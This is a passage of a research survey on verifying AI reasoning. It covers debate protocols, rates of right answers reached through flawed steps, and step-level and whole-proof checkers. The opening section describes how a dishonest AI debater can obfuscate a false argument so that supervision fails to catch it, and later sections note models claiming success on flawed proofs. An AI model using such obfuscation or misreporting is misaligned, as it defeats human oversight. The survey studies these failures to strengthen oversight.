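These calculations all treat errors as accidents, but errors can also occur where checking is hardest, especially if a model gains something when a wrong argument passes. Researchers have studied this problem through *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that a person cannot judge unaided. In the recursive version, one AI system splits its claim into subclaims and a second system picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. The person never has to read the whole argument, which may be too long even for the AI systems to write out, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

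Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe one way this can fail, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into subclaims so that at least one must be false, but neither side can feasibly work out which.

For example, let x be the product of two different, very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime but does not reveal a factor. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor of x. Nine of these claims are true. The opponent knows that one is false, but finding it amounts to factoring x, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. An opponent who picks a range at random has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the false claim. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten more, so the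 chance of following the error through d rounds is 1 in 10ᵈ.

Step scores fail here even if they are perfectly calibrated. A verifier that can't tell the ranges apart should give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The mean and minimum of these scores are both 90%, and the product is 35%, but the argument is certainly wrong. The scores don't capture the fact that the ten claims cannot all be true.

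### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 researchers proposed a version of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the false claim. A corrected account appears in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the *prover*, argues for an answer, and another, the *estimator*, gives probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
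2. The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims whose answers determine whether it is true.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims, which implies a new probability for the claim itself. On average, the prover gains if the new probability differs from the earlier one in the direction it bet on, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
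5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subclaim. In the last round a person's judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. With the ten ranges, the estimator can treat x as almost certainly not prime, with exactly one range containing a factor and each range equally likely to be that one. These estimates are consistent, so the prover can't profit from the first bet. If the prover picks a range to pursue, the claim that it contains no factor is probably true, and the estimator's 90% is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split into ten, the estimate is off by about one point. To make a large profit, the prover would have to know where the factor is.

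The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover gets at least a certain average payoff, whatever the estimator does, provided that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is *stable*. Second, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff without using vastly more computation. The estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. Each extra subclaim multiplies this factor by eight, so the prover has to split its claims into only a few parts at a time.

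An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims create only small doubts about its conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion should change with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

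A solution in which every step is necessary is much less stable. If it has ten steps and exactly one, chosen at random, is wrong, each step is wrong 10% of the time but the solution is wrong every time. This gives ρ = 10, the largest value possible with ten subclaims. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ over d rounds, so for such an argument the protocol does little better than disputing subclaims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical claims may need machine-checked proofs in Lean, with debate reserved for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

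The protocol may reject a correct argument if the argument isn't stable, but its guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. That guarantee concerns average payoffs, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict in every debate. The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists, but the proof's construction needs the right answers, so it can't be used to build one. It is an open question whether ordinary training would find such an estimator, and the paper contains no experiments with language models.

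The theorem also takes the person's final judgements as correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler form of debate in which the judge sometimes gives a wrong verdict and the debaters have to learn from those verdicts. It constructs problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong k times, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answers directly, k errors in those answers need add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term.

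## Right answers reached through wrong steps

Response C adds 3 and 1.50 where it should multiply them, but still gives Mira the right change because both operations give 4.50. Usually, a right answer that follows a wrong step involves less coincidence. The answer may not have depended on the wrong step, or the model may have corrected the step a few lines later. How much the wrong step matters depends on why the answer was still right.

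### How the answer survives

A solution can reach the right answer because two errors cancel. In a problem from Guo and colleagues' *Right Is Not Enough*, a station has four passwords, A to D, and each week it picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. It uses A in week 1, and the task is to find the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model correctly uses Pₙ₊₁ = (1 − Pₙ)/3, where Pₙ is the probability for week n, and works through the weeks to get 61/243. It then checks this against a general formula, Pₙ = 1/4 + (9/4)(−1/3)ⁿ. The plus sign should be a minus, and as written the formula gives a probability of −1/2 for week 1. But when the model substitutes n = 7, it also drops the minus sign from (−1/3)⁷, which cancels the first error and gives 1/4 + 1/972 = 61/243.

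The annotators marked this reasoning as flawed and described the right answer as a paradoxical product of two mistakes. That seems too harsh, because the model had already derived the answer correctly before it wrote the formula. Without the check, the solution would contain no errors.

Other right answers rest on a guess. Another problem in the same collection gives a function f with f(0) = 1008 and two conditions that hold for every real x:

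f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

The task is to find f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f is quadratic, solved for the coefficients and answered 504, which is correct. But f need not be quadratic, since adding sin(πx/2) to the model's function gives another function that meets every condition. The answer was still correct because the conditions determine f at every multiple of 4, including 2016, but the model's solution does not show this. Applying the first condition three times shows that f rises by at most 2(x + 1) + 2(x + 5) + 2(x + 9) = 6(x + 5) between x and x + 12. The second condition requires f to rise by at least that much, so each move from x to x + 4 must add exactly 2(x + 1), and 504 such moves lead from 0 to 2016.

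When a question has few possible answers, faulty reasoning often leads to the right one. Part of one physics question in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* is whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The answer was correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

A model that reaches the right answer through wrong steps may sometimes have been able to produce that answer without them. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions that jump to the right answer from reasoning that does not lead there. When models had to answer the same problems without any working, the right answer was among their top candidates for 83% of the problems, compared with 63% for problems where the solutions had other kinds of flaws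 but still reached the right answer. Memorised answers would explain the difference, but so would easier problems or a narrower range of plausible answers.

A false step can also leave the answer unaffected because no later step uses it. If response A had added that the pen costs twice as much as a notebook, that would be false, since two notebooks cost £3, but the change would still be £2. In other cases, the model corrects the false step before giving its answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calculates the mass of an ethoxy group (one oxygen, two carbon and five hydrogen atoms) as 16 + 13 = 31, corrects this to 16 + 29 = 45, and bases its answer on the corrected figure.

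Idle and withdrawn errors are very common in models that reason at length. Lee and colleagues traced which steps contributed to the final answer when QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B worked on competition mathematics and hard science questions. Of the wrong steps, 79.6% had no link to the final answer, 14.4% contributed to a wrong answer and 6.0% contributed to a right one. Language models judged the steps and identified the links. A missed link would make a harmful step look idle, so the 79.6% may be too high.

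Finally, a solution can reach a true conclusion without proving it. Asked for all non-negative whole numbers m and n with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m², a model in Guo's collection found that n = 0 works and that 1 to 6 do not. It dismissed 8 and 10 with a false rule, that two numbers can have a square product only if their greatest common divisor is a square. The rule fails for 2 and 8, whose product is 16 and whose greatest common divisor is 2. The model never considered 7, 9 or anything above 10. Its answer, that m and n are both 0, is correct. Deleting the error would repair the password solution but not this one, because no proof would be left.

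### Harder problems, more flawed right answers

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) showed that right answers come with flawed reasoning more often as problems get harder. The team collected solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and kept equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution, using a reference solution. Three annotators read each one, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded the solutions on which no three annotators agreed, about 30% of the total.

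| Problem set | Level | Solutions with a right final answer | Of these, with an error in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

ProcessBench also excludes the few solutions, under 1%, that had a wrong answer but no error that the annotators could find. These might be cases where every step is correct but the solution is wrong, so ProcessBench can't show how common that failure is.

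The models are long out of date and the percentages with them, but there is a reason to expect the same slope from any model. Suppose that a model reasons soundly on a share s of problems and always gets those right, and that on the rest it lands on the right answer anyway with probability g. The share of its right answers that come from unsound reasoning is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 20% of the time (g = 20%), it produces about 2% of the right answers when the model reasons soundly on 90% of the problems, and 44% when the model reasons soundly on 20%. The share rises because the model reasons soundly on fewer problems, while g stays the same.

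Newer models also take more shortcuts on harder problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts such as guessing, numerical search and trying out candidate answers. Frontier models used them in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

### What the newer counts measure

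Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off. They report that 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong, and that 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. Both figures are shares of steps, pooled across solutions. It would be easy to misread the first as a share of solutions, which is much higher. The paper's table covers 997 solutions:

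| | All steps correct | At least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong final answer | 18 | 591 |

Half of the right answers therefore came with at least one wrong step.

A language model judged the steps under instructions to assume that the earlier steps were correct, so its judgments reflect local validity rather than strict correctness. That helps explain why half of the steps in failed solutions count as correct.

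The judge also saw the correct final answer, which may have made it more lenient towards solutions that matched. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, eight models checked solutions with correct final answers for errors. On average, they flagged 52% of the flawed solutions when they had no reference answer and 44% when they had one. There were only 24 flawed solutions, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that knowing the answer helped.

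Guo and colleagues had graduate students in mathematics judge the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained on final answers. The models got 117 of 146 olympiad-style problems right, and the students found the reasoning sound in 58 of those, again about half. Logical fallacies made up 59.8% of the flaws and guessing 34.1%. The paper also states that 57.7% of a sample from OpenMathReasoning, a public training set, had flawed reasoning, but its own table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers from that source with *sound* reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) gives a somewhat lower range for flawed reasoning, 20% to 40% of right answers across various models.

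### Why the rates differ so much

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports by far the lowest share of right answers reached through a false step, although its physics questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 154 right answers, and 24 of those solutions (16%) contained a false step. Better models may partly explain the low rate, but the labeling rule also affects it.

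| Source | Right-answer solutions with an error | Who judged | Does a missing justification count as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, hardest set | 51.8% | Mathematicians | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | 50.4% | Mathematics graduate students | Yes |
| Xie, Zhao and colleagues | 50.0% | A language model | Not specified in its instructions |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 15.6% | Physicists and language models, with a final human decision | No |

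Under the physics rule, a solution that tested a few small cases and stated a true conclusion could pass if it said nothing false. But the rule also counts harmless falsehoods, which make up most of the 24. Eight were in lines that the model was only exploring or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that could not change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions, one of them about the violin mute. The rate is 16% if harmless errors count and about 1% if they don't.

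Ren and colleagues instead ask whether a solution uses the skill that the problem is testing, so the same technique can pass on one problem and fail on another. In one of their examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, listed the primes nearby and multiplied runs of six until one matched. They count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended derivation. But the search does prove the answer, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so no other six primes could give the same product. Every step is valid and the solution is complete, so it would pass a test of whether the reasoning is sound.

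Their overall rates also depend on an automatic judge and are better read as rough estimates. The team calls them lower bounds because the judge caught only 61% of the solutions that experts had flagged. But the judge flagged nearly as many solutions as the experts did, 32.4% against 35.2%, so about a third of its flags must have been false alarms.

Whether a response can be right despite wrong steps also depends on the task. If a question asks for a number, a model can find it without being able to justify it, just as a contestant who only has to fill in a blank might sensibly assume that an unknown function f is quadratic. If a question asks for a proof, it already states the conclusion, so a response with a flawed proof fails even if it ends with that conclusion. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on proof problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models almost always claimed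 success, but they often used unjustified steps, and o3-mini frequently skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial".

International Mathematical Olympiad problems that ask for a value also require a proof that the value is right. Guo's models gave the right value on 13 of 31 such problems, but none of the 13 solutions was sound. Grading the proofs as well as the final answers would therefore have lowered their score from 42% to zero.

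### What a right answer is still worth

A right answer therefore doesn't reliably show that the reasoning behind it was sound, but it makes sound reasoning more likely. In the Qwen3-8B sample, 50% of the solutions with a right answer had only correct steps, compared with 3% of those with a wrong one. Conversely, 92% of the 212 solutions with only correct steps had the right answer, compared with 25% of the rest.

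A rule that accepted only solutions whose steps all passed, regardless of the final answer, would have accepted 18 wrong answers in that sample and rejected 194 right ones. Some of those 194 deserved rejection, but the table doesn't show how many had an argument that remained valid without the wrong step. The results would probably be worse in ordinary use, because a step checker seldom has the correct answer, as this judge did. A stricter checker would not solve the problem. If it caught both sign errors in the password solution, it would reject a response that had already worked out the answer correctly, week by week.

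## Checking the steps and the whole together

Guo and colleagues had experts review 137 proofs from the user studies of LeanSide, their tool for checking students' proofs. The experts found no wrong step in 80 of the proofs, but 24 of those 80 were incomplete. For a verifier that accepted every proof without a wrong step, 30% of the accepted proofs would have been incomplete. Reading the whole proof should catch such gaps, but a reader checking a long proof all at once can miss a false detail in the middle. Verifiers therefore differ in how much of a proof they check at a time.

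| What the verifier reads at one time | What it returns | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole solution | A verdict, often with a list of errors | A false detail in a plausible argument |
| One step and everything before it | A verdict on that step | A missing case, or a mistake that shows only later |
| One piece and the premises it names | A verdict on that piece | A proof of the wrong claim, or a mistake that the division into pieces hid |
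| Each piece, then the whole | Verdicts on the pieces and on the solution | An error that both readings overlook for the same reason |

### The case for checking every step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) makes the strongest case for step checking. It argues that plausible passages mislead a model that reads a whole proof at once. Its test uses 21 proofs that AI systems wrote for First Proof, a set of problems from mathematicians' own research. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

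The paper's agent does not simply look for mistakes. It writes out each step in more detail, keeping the same conclusion and the same route to it. If it can't, the step may contain a gap. It also lists what each step relies on:

- The *local context* contains statements from the proof itself that still apply at that point. An assumption made for one case, for instance, lapses when the case ends.
- *Outside knowledge* contains theorems and other non-trivial facts that the proof does not establish. Each needs a proof or a precise source, and a reason why it applies here.
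- The *background theory* contains routine facts, such as the rules of arithmetic.

In the usual proof that √2 is irrational, one step goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". This step relies on the local context that a is a whole number and a² is even, and on the outside knowledge that any whole number with an even square is even.

Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" once its detailed version is coherent and all the outside knowledge it uses is supported. It becomes "flawed" only if the agent can state exactly what is false or invalid. The agent then re-examines that objection and may withdraw it. The agent can also split a step that covers too much. It accepts a proof when every step is verified. It rejects a proof when it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five rounds in a row, so some rejections may mean only that the agent failed to close a gap.

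The paper compares the agent with three simpler verifiers. An invalid proof counted as caught only if the verifier also identified a wrong step. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Right in total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
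| The step-checking agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The whole-proof baseline therefore caught about 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, while the agent rejected all 10 but failed to verify 3 valid ones. All three simpler verifiers repeatedly accepted one invalid proof in topology. It relied on the rule that if one space covers another twice, its compactly supported Euler characteristic (a number assigned to each space) is twice the other's. The rule holds for finite cell complexes, but the proof applied it to infinite ones. The agent has to list such a rule as outside knowledge and find support for it, rather than accept it because the proof states it confidently.

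The agent rejected the three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. One assumes that a certain group is linear, which specialists take for granted but the agent would not. The agent accepted this proof once it had the reference solution. The other two proofs, both for the same problem, divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. These entries are positive in practice, but the stated conditions allow them to be zero. A careful referee might have raised the same objection.

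These results are weaker evidence for the agent's bookkeeping than they first appear. Checking one sentence at a time, without the three lists, also gave 18 right verdicts. The full method caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. That is preferable for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting invalid proofs, but it does not make the verifier more accurate overall.

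The sample is also so small that a verifier that accepted 26% of invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 5% of the time. It isn't a random sample of invalid proofs either, because two were added specifically to make the set harder.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading each proof as a whole, got the best score. Asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", it judged all 21 proofs correctly. The paper suggests that Gemini may have learned from public discussion of the problems, but GPT-5.4 could have had the same advantage. Runs whose logs mention First Proof were discarded, but this doesn't show what a model learned in training.

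### Dividing a proof into self-contained pieces

A sentence is often a poor unit for checking, because it may depend on a definition from several pages earlier. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite the proof as a series of *modules*. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in ordinary language. It also inherits the premises of the section around it, such as "let S be a vector space". A graph records which modules use the conclusions of which others, and it must not contain a loop, because that would make the argument circular. *VeryTrace* (2026) has a program do a similar check on reasoning in a formal notation, confirming that each step cites only premises that earlier steps established.

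The verifier then checks one module at a time. It receives the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the premises and conclusions of the earlier modules it uses, but not their proofs. It must confirm that the earlier modules' premises hold before the current module uses their conclusions. Checking a single module can therefore catch one kind of error that spans steps, the use of an earlier result under the wrong assumptions.

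In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly inferred from this that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the early result, but its members have opposite signs. The verifier detected the invalid inference when the early result was placed next to the lemma's proof.

The modules also keep each check short. Suppose a module's premises, conclusion and proof are each at most L characters long, and modules are nested at most D sections deep. A module can cite at most about L others, since each citation takes at least one character, and it inherits premises from at most D sections. The text for one check is then at most proportional to L(L + D + 1), however many modules the proof contains. The number of checks still grows with the length of the proof, and someone must first divide the proof faithfully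 into short modules.

After the module checks, another model call, the *calibrator*, turns the objections into a verdict. In the tests on *Hard2Verify*, the calibrator also received the original steps, so the method included a second reading of the solution. The calibrator decided whether each objection was genuine, graded the steps again, and could add errors that the module checks had missed. The team ran the whole procedure up to eight times and counted an error if any run found it.

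On *Hard2Verify*, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, the method and a plain whole-solution reading both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. The second test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. The method found more of these errors than the plain reading did and raised fewer objections that matched no corrected error, though roughly 40% of the errors were missed by both. The third test used 16 First Proof solutions in which referees had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, a single run of the method found 66% of them and the plain reading found 54%, a difference of about three errors, at almost the same precision.

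The team's tests of partial versions on *Hard2Verify* show more about where the benefit comes from:

| Version | Success at finding wrong steps |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as modules, but checked in one call | Better than the plain reading, worse than the full method |
| Modules checked separately, with every objection taken as true | Worse than the plain reading |
| Original steps checked separately, with the whole solution in view | More cautious, needing about 56 calls to find as many wrong steps as one plain reading |
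| Original steps checked separately, with no other steps in view | More misses and more false alarms than with the whole solution in view |

Splitting the work into many calls did not help by itself. Rewriting the proof with explicit premises helped even when the model then read it in one go. The second reading mattered most, since without it the module checks did worse than a plain reading of the original. This result is the best evidence among these systems for checking the steps and the whole together, although the calibrator both filters objections and looks for new ones, and the test does not separate those effects. Each run of the full method also needs about ten module checks as well as the rewriting and calibration, while the plain reading takes one call.

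A model may repair a faulty argument while rewriting it. Barkallah and colleagues forbid such repairs in the instructions and have a model compare each module with the original. Dropping the comparison reduced accuracy only slightly and saved about a quarter of the cost. Checking the modules also can't show whether the final theorem is the right one, so for the First Proof solutions the team added a separate check that compares the theorem with the assigned problem.

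### Reviewing sections, then the assembled proof

*Stellar Colosseum*, which Google researchers published in September 2026, builds proofs as well as checking them. Once the system has a workable strategy, it divides the proof into sections and lists which earlier sections each one may use. A local reviewer compares each finished section with its assigned task and with the sections it depends on. If a section fails, the system rewrites only that section.

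When all the sections are ready, a global verifier receives the original problem, the complete document and a record of the local reviews. It is told to judge the proof against the original problem, to read to the end even if it finds a fatal gap, and not to treat a local approval as proof.

The researchers want this second review to catch mismatched assumptions, shifting definitions, omitted cases, and conclusions that differ from the original target. Another reason for it is that a local reviewer can approve a result conditionally, and a later section may then use that result as though nothing remained to prove. The local review records the condition, so the global verifier can check whether the assembled proof has dropped it.

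The global review starts from 16 independent readings, which the system merges in stages. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, so the system does not take a majority vote. If one section misuses a result from another, the final review names both sections. The system can then repair them, or return to looking for a strategy if the main idea has failed.

The researchers did not test Colosseum without the global review, so the review's separate effect is unknown. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorem-proving tasks from theoretical computer science papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the theorems by itself and 54.0% within Colosseum. That gain also reflects the search for strategies, the division into sections, the local reviews and far more computation.

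Some indirect evidence comes from a different comparison, in which the researchers ran Colosseum with two models and had to choose between two proofs of each theorem. Relying on the system's own verifier for the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof gave 64.7% accuracy. Asking Gemini 3.7 Flash for eight fresh critiques of that proof, and keeping the proof if at least five approved it, gave 71.0%. Fresh readings by a different model therefore still helped after all the internal reviews. Both rules used verdicts on a whole proof, so the result is better evidence for using an independent reader than for preferring global review to local review.

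### Checking for a complete proof path

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem prover, instead of a model's judgment, to check whether a solution holds together. In its system, MATP, GPT-4o translates a logic problem and a model's response into formal logic. The prover marks each step true if the problem's premises imply it, false if they contradict it, and unknown otherwise. This differs from local validity, because the prover compares each step with the original premises and ignores the earlier steps.

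MATP then looks for a *proof path*. It goes through the true steps in order and keeps each one that doesn't follow from those it has already kept. Finally, the prover checks whether the kept steps alone settle the question. MATP sorts right answers into four categories, depending on whether all the steps are correct and whether they contain a proof path. It sorts wrong answers into two, depending on whether any step is wrong.

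Checking the steps and the whole solution together distinguishes failures that a step score would merge. In one problem, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether Fiona is not big. It correctly showed that Anne is big, and its answer happened to be right. Every step passed, but the steps did not lead to the conclusion. In another problem, GPT-4o correctly derived that Bob is white and then gave the wrong answer.

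To test the classification, the team took 200 correct chains of reasoning and altered most of them by adding false steps, removing necessary ones, or both. MATP classified 99% of the chains correctly. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged the chains directly, they classified 81% and 90% correctly, though both models are now old. MATP took about 9 seconds per problem, compared with 6 for GPT-4o and 96 for DeepSeek-R1.

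The path check uses only what is written in the response, so a sound response can fail if it omits a fact given in the problem. A response could also pass by just copying out the relevant premises, since the prover supplies the missing inferences. Under the rule as Zheng and colleagues describe it, even the right conclusion could enter the path as an unexplained step, because the problem's premises imply it.

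Translation limits the method too. MATP failed to analyse about 1% of responses on two collections with simple, regular sentences, but 32% on FOLIO, whose problems use more natural English. MATP also needs the correct answer in advance, because it detects bad translations by checking whether the prover's result for the conclusion matches the known answer.

### Scoring the reasoning without dividing it

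Wang and colleagues avoid steps altogether. Their Dimension-level Reward Model, published in October 2025, scores the whole reasoning in three ways:

- *Confidence* comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
- *Relevance* measures how well the reasoning fits the question, any supplied documents and the final answer.
- *Coherence* is a separate reward model's score for consistency and general quality.

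The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Unlike step scores, it can fall when two acceptable steps conflict, which is the argument for using it. The relevance score could also lower the rating of a response like B, whose reasoning does not support its answer.

To test whether the scores track correctness, the team had three models answer questions from RewardBench 2, a collection of preference tasks, and picked the response with the highest combined score. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of right answers from 67.2% for a random choice to 78.6%, and coherence alone achieved almost the same share. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, coherence alone did slightly better than the combined score. Confidence alone did worse than chance for all three models. Most of the benefit thus came from the coherence score, which an existing 70-billion-parameter reward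 model assigns to the whole response.

The paper's main questions are about answer accuracy and training, and none compares the method with a process reward model on errors that span multiple steps. Its argument about such errors is sound, but the experiments do not show that these scores detect them. The scores also don't show where an error is, and fluent nonsense could do well on all three.

### A direct comparison

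*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* compares reading a solution as a whole, checking it forward, and a combined method called PRO. The forward method, GoV, checks each block of a solution against what came before. PRO also checks whether each step is a valid basis for the next. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, PRO divides that part of the solution more finely and checks again. A model then reads the full solution and proposes up to five places where the error may have started. PRO tries a repair at each place and checks whether the conflict disappears.

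On school mathematics problems, checking in both directions made little difference. Depending on the model, PRO found the first error in 0 to 6 percentage points more of the flawed solutions than the forward check did. The largest gain was with Qwen2.5-72B, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 97% to 91%.

The difference was greater in medical reasoning, where a claim can look reasonable after an earlier wrong turn. The results for Qwen2.5-32B show the trade-off:

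| Method | Correct solutions accepted | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution in one reading | 98.7% | 17.8% |
| Forward check of each block | 81.8% | 27.6% |
| PRO | 71.1% | 40.0% |

PRO located the most errors but also rejected the most correct solutions. In an arithmetic task with adjustable problem size, the forward check was slightly ahead on the smallest problems, but PRO led by about 10 points on the largest. The models are no longer current, but the pattern makes sense because an early mistake in a longer solution can affect more steps before anyone notices it.

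### What each check adds and costs

Reading the whole solution is the check that takes the least work, and it can reveal that the solution omits a case or answers the wrong question. Repeating it may not reveal much more. On the First Proof solutions, additional plain readings by GPT-5.5 found almost no further errors, while additional runs of pseudo-formalization raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71%.

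Checking a proof in pieces directs attention to details and shows where each objection applies. But if the total effort is fixed, dividing the proof into n checks leaves each with only 1/n of that effort. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the division helps a human reviewer only if the pieces are so much easier to keep in mind than the whole that this makes up for the reduced effort on each. Ten pages of independent calculations would probably meet that condition, but a proof in which every line depends on every other would not.

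A verifier can check both the whole proof and its parts without running every check on every proof. The progressive method in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and so on, stopping as soon as it finds an error. With n rounds it makes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks, or 15 for four rounds. The paper found this the most efficient of its three methods. It saves checks only when it finds an error. A proof that passes has to go through every check, and each one is another chance to reject a correct proof by mistake.

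Strict checking can also leave many questions unanswered. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps and either certifies it or declines. On difficult science questions, certification raised the share of answers that were right by 31 percentage points, but the system answered only 35% of attempts. On competition mathematics, that share rose by 46 points, and the system answered 21% of attempts. On an easier set, where most answers were already right, the share rose by at most 5 points, while the share of attempts answered fell by 13 to 27 points.

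Many of the refusals came before any judge had read the reasoning. In a sample of 88 problems, 52 ended because the system failed to construct a valid set of steps. Certification also did not settle whether the reasoning was sound. Although 87.6% of the certified answers matched the answer key, outside models accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of the certified arguments. Gupta and colleagues had no human or formal check of those arguments, so they could not tell whether the system was too lenient or the outside models were too strict.

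## Turning verdicts into a reliable preference signal

A verdict that is too unreliable to certify a solution as correct can still be useful for training, because a preference pair only has to rank the better option above the worse one. But a signal can rank next steps well and whole responses badly, or the reverse.

### Two kinds of reliability

Suppose a signal scores every step and, through an aggregation rule, every response. It is *step-reliable* if, from any prefix, it usually gives the better of two next steps the higher score. It is *response-reliable* if it usually gives the better of two whole responses to the same problem the higher score. These working definitions don't specify the standard for "better", such as a right final answer or a fully correct solution. A next step is better if it makes meeting that standard more likely. The definitions also don't specify where the pairs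 come from, which matters because a signal that ranks one model's responses well may do worse on another's.

Ordinary reward models can be response-reliable without being step-reliable. Developers usually train them on pairs of finished responses and use only the score at the last token. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven models this way, and they scored the preferred response higher in 84% to 94% of pairs. Given only the first half of each response, they did so in 48% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training loss, which pull each intermediate score towards the next score and towards the final one. For the largest model, accuracy on half-responses rose from 60% to 89%, and accuracy on finished responses did not fall. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on half-responses rose only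 from 52% to 58%. Comparing half-responses is an imperfect test of step-reliability, because the two halves need not share a prefix and the label comes from the finished responses.

The opposite failure is easy to construct. Here are the scores for two responses that differ from the first step on:

| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
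| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The signal ranks the two first steps correctly. But the wrong step turns the problem into an easier one, so the steps after it score well and the wrong response has the higher mean score. Step-reliability constrains only the scores of steps that share a prefix. Once two responses diverge, their later steps have different prefixes, so step-reliability doesn't guarantee that the scores of those steps are comparable.

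### Means, minimums and products

Changing the aggregation rule can change which response ranks higher, even when the step scores stay the same. In each pair below, one response is correct and the other is wrong. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores.

| Pair | Response | Mean | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong: nine trivial steps at 0.99, one wrong step at 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
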